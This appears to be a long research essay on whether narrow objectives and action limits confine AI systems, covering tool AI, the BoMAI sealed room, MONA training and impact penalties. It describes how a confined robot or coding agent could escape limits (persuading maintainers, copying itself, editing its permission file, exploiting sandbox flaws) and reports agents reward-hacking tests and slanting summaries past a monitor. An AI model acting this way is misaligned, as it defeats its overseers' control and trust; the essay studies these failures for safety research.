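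A chess engine's moves can also carry messages. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, each move can carry just under five bits, so 40 moves can carry about 196 bits, or about 24 characters of text at eight bits each. An engine that chose its moves to spell out a message would play terrible chess, and the message would only matter if someone read it. Edits to a codebase can carry much more information. Other machines run the code, and people read the comments in it. A repair program that understood its maintainers could write a comment persuading them to drop a difficult test.

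If the designer widens only the range of actions available to the system, it may do damage, but only by accident. A chess engine connected to the switch on its opponent's charger would ignore the switch in its search, because the rules of chess don't describe what the switch does. A repair program with administrator passwords might delete a database while trying random changes, but this would be unintended, like the heating controller dimming the lights along the street.

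An engine that had the wider model and controlled the switch would have a reason to turn the charger off, even if its objective still concerned only the board. A narrow objective therefore doesn't confine a system that can model the wider world and act on it. The chess engine affects only the board because it can't represent or act on anything else.

### Threats the system cannot represent

Because a chess engine searches only chess moves, it also can't protect itself from problems outside the game. If its power cable is loose, the engine has no reason to warn anyone, and it will lose on time when the cable falls out. It depends on people to check the cable, just as the repair program depends on them to pay for its server.

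A domain-limited system can still deal with some outside threats once their effects reach its domain. When a distant maintainer withdraws a package, the repair program detects only that several tests now fail. It may find a change that makes them pass again without representing the maintainer. Like Ashby's water bath, the program can correct the damage but can't prepare for it, and it can't correct anything if the threat destroys the machine it runs on.

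Developers who narrow a system's model to limit its reach must therefore anticipate problems outside that model themselves. This is easy for a chess game that lasts an afternoon, but keeping a room warm for fifty years requires someone to monitor the energy market, the weather and the boiler. Avoiding that work may be the main reason to buy a capable controller.

### The case for tools and services

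Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows a person the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than people do but does nothing to make anyone follow them.

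A tool of this kind is limited in its actions, but its model can be as broad as its makers like. The protection depends on whether the person who reads the output can check it. A driver can see at a glance that a suggested route crosses a lake, but few people could check a ten-thousand-line change to a codebase or a fifty-year plan for a city's heating as easily.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test software. Together they could do everything people imagine a superintelligent agent doing, including research that improves AI, but no single system would need a long-term goal about the world. Drexler also held that a system with a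 narrow task can have broad knowledge. A translation system works better if it knows a lot about the world, and this knowledge doesn't give it any aim beyond translating the text.

Some doubts about both proposals are economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will keep turning tools into agents, because waiting for human approval is slow and competitors won't wait. If a coding task takes 300 steps and a programmer needs two minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take ten hours. Branwen added that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own experiments, data and calculations learns more from them.

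Coding assistants have become more autonomous, as Branwen predicted. Early ones suggested how to finish a line, and a programmer accepted or ignored the suggestion. Current ones edit files, run commands and read the results before anyone looks at their work. This shows that buyers want more autonomy, at least for software. But many of these agents still do one bounded task and then stop, much as Drexler's services would.

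Services can also affect more distant things together than any of them could alone. Suppose one service forecasts power cuts, a second recommends ways to prevent them and a third carries out whatever the second recommends. Each has a narrow job, but the three together could act on a distant power station to protect one room. Bounds on each service won't limit this unless someone also bounds what the services can do together.

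### Steering in an unfamiliar world

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, has a deeper objection to treating optimization and agency as separate things. *The ground of optimization* places optimizing systems in a class smaller than all AI services but larger than goal-directed agents. Kosoy points out that its example of an optimizing system without agency is a tree, which is not an AI. In Kosoy's view, agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent must do well across a class of worlds. Without the learning requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming would count as the same kind of risk as AI, though they need very different solutions.

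The requirement can be written as a condition. Let H be a class of possible worlds, V*(μ) the best result that anyone could get in world μ if they knew from the start that they were in it, and V(π, μ) the result that the agent's strategy π gets there. The agent must satisfy

V(π, μ) ≥ V*(μ) − ε for every μ in H,

where ε is a small allowance for what it loses while learning. (No strategy can do this if an early mistake might be impossible to undo, so the condition assumes that H contains no such traps.)

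Unlike a chess engine, which is given the rules of the only environment it has to do well in, a coding agent has to work in repositories that nobody described to it, at companies with their own servers and practices. If the tests fail every night at two o'clock, a good agent will investigate and may discover that another team restarts a database then. It now has a model of the database and the other team, although its designers never told it about either. Learning therefore tends to expand an agent's model to include whatever affects its goal.

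A learning chess engine with access to the charger switch could also discover that its opponents play worse after it presses the switch, if it sometimes did so while exploring and its records included those presses.

Designers can resist this by restricting H, for example to worlds in which source code determines the test results. However long it runs, the learner will then treat the nightly failures as noise and never fix them. Kosoy's argument therefore doesn't rule out a narrow model, but it implies that such a model would lack some of the competence people want. Kosoy also argues that agency can arise in systems that nobody designed to have it, and that this is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough to change the world's course.

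### The robot in the chalk circle

If a useful system needs a broad model, its designers may rely on limiting its actions. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates how this can fail with a hypothetical powerful robot that is useful for answering hard questions, such as how to cure cancer, but is known to seek power. Its makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The table compares the robot's ways of extending its influence with those of a coding agent that may edit only one repository.

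| How the limit fails | The robot | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Other people act for it | It promises to put someone in charge of the Earth in return for following its instructions | It persuades a maintainer to run a command on the company's server |
| It acts through a tool or a copy | It builds a helper from its own parts, or uploads its code to a nearby computer | It writes a program that acts when somebody else runs it |
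| It disables the limit | It rubs out the chalk, or damages its cameras so that it can't see the circle | It changes the file that sets its permissions |
| It does something nobody foresaw | It finds a way to "hack" its overseer's mind and has the order withdrawn | It uses an unknown flaw in the software that confines it |

Some of these methods are slow and hard to recognize. The robot might give sound advice about global warming that also raises international tension, then make itself so indispensable in the crisis that people let it out. Other methods are unforeseen, and could be as surprising as two real discoveries. Researchers have used WiFi signals to see through walls, and have changed data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, an attack called row hammer.

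Kovarik and colleagues' example shows that a limit on what a system may do directly is a weak limit on its influence if the system has a reason to get round it. The example can't show that a robot with a local goal would want to leave the circle, because they stipulate that their robot seeks power. They also assume arbitrarily powerful optimization, and take no position on whether such a system is realistic.

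Almost every method in the table also requires knowledge of something outside the circle, such as a person's ambitions or a nearby computer. A robot that modelled only the floor under its feet might smudge the chalk by accident, but it couldn't plan to recruit anyone. However, the same limit would prevent it from explaining how to cure cancer. Physical isolation would block some of the methods without limiting what the robot could model.

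A mathematical model of chess leaves out most of these methods. The pieces can't build a copy of the engine, nothing on the board enforces the rules, and there is no undiscovered physics to exploit. Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model must allow at least one such method to test the claim that limits on action fail. It would need, for example, other agents that respond flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, or restrictions that are part of the world and within the agent's reach. Each addition makes the model harder to solve exactly. A proof that an engine always stays on its board would apply to the mathematical model of chess, but not necessarily to the computer running the engine.

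### The Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers, even though mathematics looks as self-contained as chess. The hypothesis is a conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed. In the version that LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged to compute, and exterminates humanity in the process.

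Minsky's machine has an objective as narrow as a chess engine's, but it has a broader model and a wider range of actions. Its model includes the facts that computers can produce proofs and that they are made from raw materials, and its actions include getting those materials. A program that searched only through sequences of mathematical steps would not represent computer factories, just as a chess engine does not represent chargers.

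Even the machine with the broad model needs a further reason to expand. Suppose one data centre has a 1% chance of finding the proof on any given day. If the machine has no deadline and nothing can stop it, it will almost certainly succeed eventually with that one data centre. With a 30-day deadline, its chance is only 26%, and ten data centres would raise it to 95%. The machine therefore has reason to take more computers if it has a deadline, prefers to find the proof sooner, or might be switched off. That reason largely disappears once it has a proof, but persists indefinitely if no proof exists.

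On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement on how they divided the work. Alpöge says he set the task of combining two ideas that already appeared together in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogous situation. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. He credits it with tens of astonishing steps, including the proposal that one chain of constructions should be √X links long for a sum of length X.

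The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted the proof.

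So a mathematician and an AI have done Minsky's task without taking over the Earth. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and hasn't disclosed how much of them he used. But the amount was plainly far less than a planet's worth, so anyone who thought the problem was hard enough to require taking over the Earth was wrong.

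The proof is much weaker evidence about Minsky's imagined machine, which would have worked alone and valued nothing but the proof. Alpöge chose the direction and could have stopped at any time. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone and that the result took months of expert human guidance. Alpöge's account supports the point about guidance, but he also gives Claude much of the credit for the decisive ideas.

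A system that solves its problem also has no reason to seek more computers, so a failed attempt is better evidence about Minsky's concern. In August 2026, Anthropic described one in which someone told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It reported this partial result, as a human mathematician might, instead of seeking more computers as Minsky's machine would have. This is a counterexample to the idea that any capable system given this task will try to seize the means to finish it, but it is a single attempt by a model trained to do what people ask.

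The checking is relevant to the worry that an agent would never stop verifying its result. Two of the checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. An agent that valued only certainty could still doubt the hardware or set theory itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities, by contrast, declared "full confidence" once the proof had met four criteria.

Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so a file that is supposed to contain only mathematics could in principle attack the computer that compiles it. As a precaution, the communities ran the final checks on an inert export of the proof, where no such code could run. This protected the result of the checks, but not the dozens of people who had already compiled the source files on their own machines.

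Commentators disagree about what the proof implies for abilities outside mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind it to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also considers that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such a system would be a poor candidate for Minsky's scenario, because taking over the Earth's resources requires a great deal of planning outside mathematics.

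### Narrow tasks and broad models

Claude can work on number theory, but unlike a prover limited to that domain, it can also discuss power stations, contracts and office politics, because language models learn from an enormous range of text. A present-day coding agent is usually a language model given software tools and an instruction, such as to make one codebase pass its tests. The agent's task is narrow, but the model has also learned what a package maintainer is, how companies issue passwords and how to write a persuasive email.

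A chess engine searches only chess moves, so it can't consider its computer's charger. A language-model agent has no such limit. Drexler's translation example is somewhat reassuring, because knowing about power stations doesn't give an agent the goal of acquiring one. But if controlling a distant server would help the tests pass, a language-model agent can discover this, while a simple code-repair program can't.

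Removing the knowledge would be difficult and often self-defeating. An agent that had never heard of package servers couldn't diagnose a failed download, and one that can read documentation would soon learn about them anyway. Developers must therefore rely on shaping what the agent wants and limiting what it can do. To limit what it can do, they can withhold passwords, block network access and require a person's approval before the agent changes anything outside the repository. Each restriction makes the agent slower or less useful, which gives its owners a reason to relax it.

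## Isolating a task so that outside action cannot help it

An agent that knows all about power stations and package servers still gains nothing by interfering with them if doing so cannot affect its reward in time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), and presents it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. Two of its designers later helped make the camera argument. "Unambitious" means that the agent doesn't seek power over the outside world, and "asymptotically" means that the proof covers only the long run.

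### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by printing text on a screen. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. The agent chooses its text to maximize reward in the current episode, and rewards in later episodes don't affect its choice.

The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends immediately, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange. The door opens only after that. The next episode starts when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

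Suppose the operator asks for a change that makes a codebase pass its tests. The agent might know that the tests would be easier to pass if it controlled the server that supplies the packages, and it might even persuade the operator to help it get control. But the operator can't do anything about the server without leaving the room, and by then the agent has received all the reward it cares about, so control of the server would come too late to help.

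This works only if the room lets no information out. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum and another concrete shell with a metal screen that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, a mechanism erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole room. They consider the job much safer than coal mining, and think a nation or a large company could afford the room. They even check whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. (A human body stops about one every few years.)

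### Control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what. It has nodes for the agent's decision, for events, and for the rewards the agent is trying to maximize, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent has a control incentive on an event X if it could get more reward by controlling X. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

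decision → X → reward,

with any number of steps in between. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, since the effect might be too small to matter. Without a path, there is no incentive.

BoMAI's diagram contains two important chains:

this episode's text → the room → this episode's reward

this episode's text → the room → the outside world → the next episode's room → the next episode's reward

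The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, which its effects on the outside world can't increase. It therefore has an incentive to control the room but not the outside world.

The operator is in the room too, so the agent does have a reason to influence them. It will look for a convincing answer, which will be the correct one only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer later and try again. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also suggests sealing two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question. Both lose if the door opens early, so neither can win the argument by gaining power outside.

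They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But an operator who does nothing can't use the agent's answer either. If the answer is a change to a codebase, somebody has to install it. Because the agent is indifferent to the outside world, it has no motive to damage the company's other systems, but it also has no reason to make sure that the change doesn't harm them.

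### The memory cell

The diagram shows how rewards really arise, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about where they come from. It has to learn these beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues warn that it could learn the wrong ones. When the door opens, this episode's rewards are already in the computer's memory. The agent might conclude that its reward is the number a memory cell eventually holds, rather than the number the operator entered. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell to a 1.

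As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs predict the same rewards, so experience can't show which is correct. The paper concludes more generally that a reassuring diagram doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent.

The proposed remedy is a penalty on memory. BoMAI considers a huge set of computer programs, each of which is a model of how its text leads to replies and rewards. At the start of each episode it picks the most probable program and plans with that one alone. A program can use unlimited memory between episodes, but during an episode it has only ℓ memory cells, and its starting probability includes the factor

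β^ℓ,

where β is between 0 and 1. Programs that need more memory during an episode therefore start out less probable.

A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened outside. If reward in a program depends on the memory cell, the program must compute during the episode what the operator will do after leaving and how that will change the cell, because it has to produce a reward before the episode ends. This should take extra memory.

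For example, suppose the memory-cell program needs ten more cells than the correct program but is a thousand times more probable on other grounds, such as simplicity. If β is 0.9, the ten extra cells multiply its probability by about 0.35, and the memory-cell program stays far ahead. If β is 0.5, they multiply it by 1/1,024, which puts the correct program just in front, where it stays because the two programs make the same predictions. But a lower β also makes the correct program less probable at the start, since it needs memory too, so the agent may need more experience to find it.

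The 2021 version of the design also counts a program's internal states, treating each doubling in their number as one more memory cell. Otherwise, a program could avoid the penalty by storing its information about the outside world in those states.

### What the theorem establishes

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if what it treats as reward doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's text caused in the same episode. Their Space Requirements assumption is that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough under the agent's actual behavior needs more memory during an episode than the true model.

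The Eventual Benignity theorem follows from that assumption. If Mᵢ is the model that the agent picks for episode i, then

lim P(after some episode, every Mᵢ is benign) = 1 as β → 0.

With a harsh enough memory penalty, designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models.

The proof has three steps. After enough episodes, the chosen model becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. With a harsh enough penalty, the chosen model also very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses so little memory must be benign.

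The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes, and the paper has only informal arguments about the time before then. According to these arguments, the agent should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A human mentor, who takes over some episodes while the agent still has much to learn, could reinforce this lesson. The argument is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model would enter the room already knowing a great deal about the outside world and would still have to learn what opening the door does.

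The evidence for the Space Requirements assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard to see whether larger environments need larger models. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The widest layer had 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 state variables and 20 units for a task with two, but only eight for a task with three. They describe this evidence as preliminary and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing the room with the whole world. According to a later note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about an early version of the design, the assumption replaced two others that the argument had relied on.

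Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because the true model must be among those it considers, so it would have to simulate the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives. If it could do this, it would eventually collect at least as much reward as its human mentor. The paper compares the design to minimax, an idealized method of choosing chess moves that was developed long before strong chess programs existed.

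### Threats that reach the room during an episode

In BoMAI's diagram, nothing from outside affects the room during an episode. A real room would need electricity, however, and a power cut could stop the computer before the agent had collected its reward. This adds another chain:

the power station → the room → this episode's reward

The agent still has no control incentive on the power station, because nothing it prints can affect the station until the episode is over. It may foresee the power cut but can't prevent it. At most it can adapt inside the room, for example by giving its best answers first.

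People outside therefore have to protect the power supply, the cooling and the walls. The explosives make this harder, because an earthquake that cracked the concrete could let air into a vacuum and destroy the room, even if no information had escaped.

The agent may also work against some precautions. It gets no reward after the door opens, so if it expects more reward from the rest of the episode, it has a reason to keep the operator inside. So an operator who feels ill and is considering leaving shouldn't rely on the agent's medical advice.

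These drawbacks are modest for a task that fits into one episode, but they grow for a codebase that people need to maintain for years. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 changes had a 1% chance of breaking each of eight tests, so about 77 changes would break at least one. An ordinary program outside the room could run the tests and call an operator after each failure. If each repair took two hours, the operator would spend about 154 hours in the sealed room. Somebody would also have to copy every package into the room beforehand, since fetching a missing one would end the episode.

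The agent's reward doesn't depend on whether its work needs repair later. Given a tidy fix and one that will break next week, it prefers the tidy one only if the operator rewards that fix more today. BoMAI couldn't hold a room at 21 °C for fifty years. It could write a heating plan, but the operator would have to reward the plan before anyone knew whether it worked. For long tasks, the operator therefore has to predict the long-term results of the agent's work.

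### Training one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) build that kind of foresight into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA doesn't need a sealed room, and its agents can act over many steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards,

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

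where T is the last step. An early action that makes a later reward easier to get therefore becomes more likely, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA trains each action only on

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for that step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

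Suppose a coding agent breaks into a package server at step 3, and this helps the tests pass at step 40. If nobody notices, ordinary training reinforces the break-in. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approved of it or it brought an immediate reward.

Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has none. The table adds BoMAI for comparison.

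| What the agent may have an incentive to control | Ordinary training | BoMAI | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for the present step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person who gives that reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards for later steps in the same episode | Yes | Yes | No |
| The outside world, for the sake of later rewards | Yes | No | No |

MONA sets no fixed limit on how far an agent's actions can reach. If the overseer thinks it sensible to send a correction to a package's maintainer, training will reinforce doing so. MONA therefore allows ordinary source defence, which BoMAI can't carry out, but it depends on the overseer to recognize which distant actions are acceptable.

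### Three tests against ordinary training

The first experiment resembles the codebase example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the ten tests it passed.

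After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

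In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

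0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA agents scored about that much. Agents with ordinary training scored higher by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never penalized them. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

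The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, was a puzzle on a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By first blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push in both boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training.

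These experiments are good evidence that a shorter training horizon can prevent a harmful plan that takes several steps. They are weaker evidence about influence over distant parts of the world, because the agents tampered only with parts of their own task and had no faraway resources to take or faraway threats to stop.

### Where MONA depends on the overseer

The overseer must judge each step without waiting to see how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval of a loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that nationality influenced the copy's decisions without the copy detecting it. Similarly, an overseer who waited a year and rewarded an agent's changes to a codebase based on whether they had lasted would be bringing back ordinary training.

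The overseer in Camera Dropbox had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with two simple learned models, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath tried most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show that an imperfect overseer keeps MONA safe.

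Relying on foresight that people can understand may also limit what the agent achieves. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found "Move 37" of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because experts at first took the move for a blunder. They considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

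MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. If a single command could give a coding agent control of a company's servers, the short horizon would not help unless the overseer recognized the danger. The DeepMind team advises keeping each step too small to do unacceptable harm, but admits that this may severely constrain very capable systems.

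MONA also does not remove goals that an agent already has. It stops reinforcement learning from rewarding long-term schemes, but a language model may have picked up long-term aims from earlier training and may pursue them anyway. BoMAI avoids this problem in theory because it calculates every action from the current episode's reward. Putting a present-day language model in BoMAI's sealed room would isolate it physically, but would not guarantee that it cared only about the current episode.

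## Penalties for effects outside the target region

In the Bit Universe, even a tiny penalty for each burned bit would have made the agent stop once its target was complete. An impact penalty deliberately adds a similar term to an agent's objective, penalizing changes to the world beyond its task. It requires neither a sealed room nor an overseer who approves every step. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe this as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction, and find it hard to formalize.

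At each step, the agents in Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) receive

r − β·d,

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from a comparison state called the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. Nobody has to list the forbidden effects. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment. An agent making an omelette should still break the eggs, because it can't do the task otherwise.

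### Two ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further charge. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over every state the world could be in:

d = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

S is the set of possible states, |S| is the number of states, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. The sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is the expected value of γᴺ on the best route, where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching x. Because of the "max", only states that have become harder to reach add to the penalty.

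Suppose the world has four states, because the room is either warm or cold and a neighbour's oil tank is either full or empty. The controller can warm or cool the room at will. It can empty the tank but never refill it. Tonight the room is cold and the tank is full, so a controller that does nothing can still reach all four states. If it warms the room with electricity, it can still reach all four, and d is 0. If it burns the neighbour's oil, it loses the two states with a full tank. With γ equal to 1,

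d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

If a warm room is worth 1 and the stolen oil would save 0.2 in electricity, the controller leaves the oil alone when β is above 0.4. If the oil is the only source of heat, β must be above 2.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

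R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s),

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Each i is an auxiliary goal the designer adds for comparison. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a and then pursued i as well as possible. Dividing by SCALE makes the units of these rewards irrelevant.

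Suppose the auxiliary goals are to light the stairwell and to heat the neighbour's flat, and that after doing nothing the controller could earn 10 from either. Burning the oil would leave the first at 10 and cut the second to 0, so PENALTY is 10 and SCALE is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the scaled penalty is about 0.34. If the controller instead takes over a power station, after which it could earn 30 from either goal, PENALTY is 40 and the scaled penalty is 1.34. Relative reachability would not penalize the takeover if every state remained as easy to reach. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from acquiring power as well as from breaking things.

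The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They suggest this works because the abilities to achieve different goals are linked. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

### A fire that the agent did not start

The choice of baseline matters most when the world is changing by itself. Suppose the controller's room is in a building of ten flats. A fire started by a neighbour has burned out one flat and will destroy the other nine within the hour if nothing is done. The controller can close a fire door that protects only its own flat, turn on the sprinklers and put the fire out, or do nothing. Let d be the number of flats whose condition in an hour differs from the baseline.

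| Baseline | Do nothing | Close the fire door | Put the fire out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (ten intact flats) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Inaction since the start (ten burned flats) | 0 | 1 | 9, charged again at every later step |
| Inaction at this step (ten burned flats) | 0 | 1 | 9, charged once |

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. A penalty for departing from it gives the controller a reason to put the fire out, even if its own room is safe. But it also gives the controller a reason to prevent other irreversible changes, such as a neighbour knocking down a wall or eating dinner. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. So a penalty meant to confine a controller that cared only about one room would give it a reason to stop changes anywhere in the world.

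The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Measuring the penalty from this baseline gives the controller no reason to stop the neighbours from eating, because they would have eaten anyway. But the building would have burned, so its survival counts as a lasting departure from the baseline. Once the controller has collected its reward for keeping the room warm, it can end the penalty by lighting the fire again. Offsetting is the term for an agent undoing the effects of its own success in this way.

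The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Using the sprinklers incurs one penalty, and relighting the fire would incur another, so the controller has no reason to offset the sprinklers' effect. However, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the penalty never gives the controller a reason to stop a fire. It will act only to protect its own room, and the fire door does that for a ninth of the sprinklers' penalty, so the controller uses the door and the other eight flats burn.

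With this measure, both inaction baselines favour boundary defence over source defence. Designers usually want this from a heating controller, but not in this case. Relative reachability with γ equal to 1 does not penalise putting the fire out, because an intact flat can still burn while a burned one can't be restored, so no state becomes unreachable. The penalty still gives the controller no reason to save the neighbours.

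The stepwise baseline can miss slow effects. If the controller leaves a heater against a curtain, nothing is different a minute later, and after that the baseline already includes the coming fire. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one that follows the action and one that follows doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both. The controller is then penalized when it puts the heater there, but afterwards it has no reason to move the heater away. Flo, in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. An incentive to offset would make an agent relight a fire it had put out, but also put out a fire it had lit.

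Under an inaction baseline, an AI is also not penalized for damage that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an AI driver is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, our controller could burn the furniture from a doomed flat without penalty. A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but choosing that default requires knowing what driving is for. Krakovna's slides from a talk (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question. For a controller already running a boiler, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the boiler on or letting it go out.

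### Sushi, vases and an off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs. A score of 1 meant that the agent behaved as intended, and 0 meant that it showed the unwanted behavior that the world was designed to detect.

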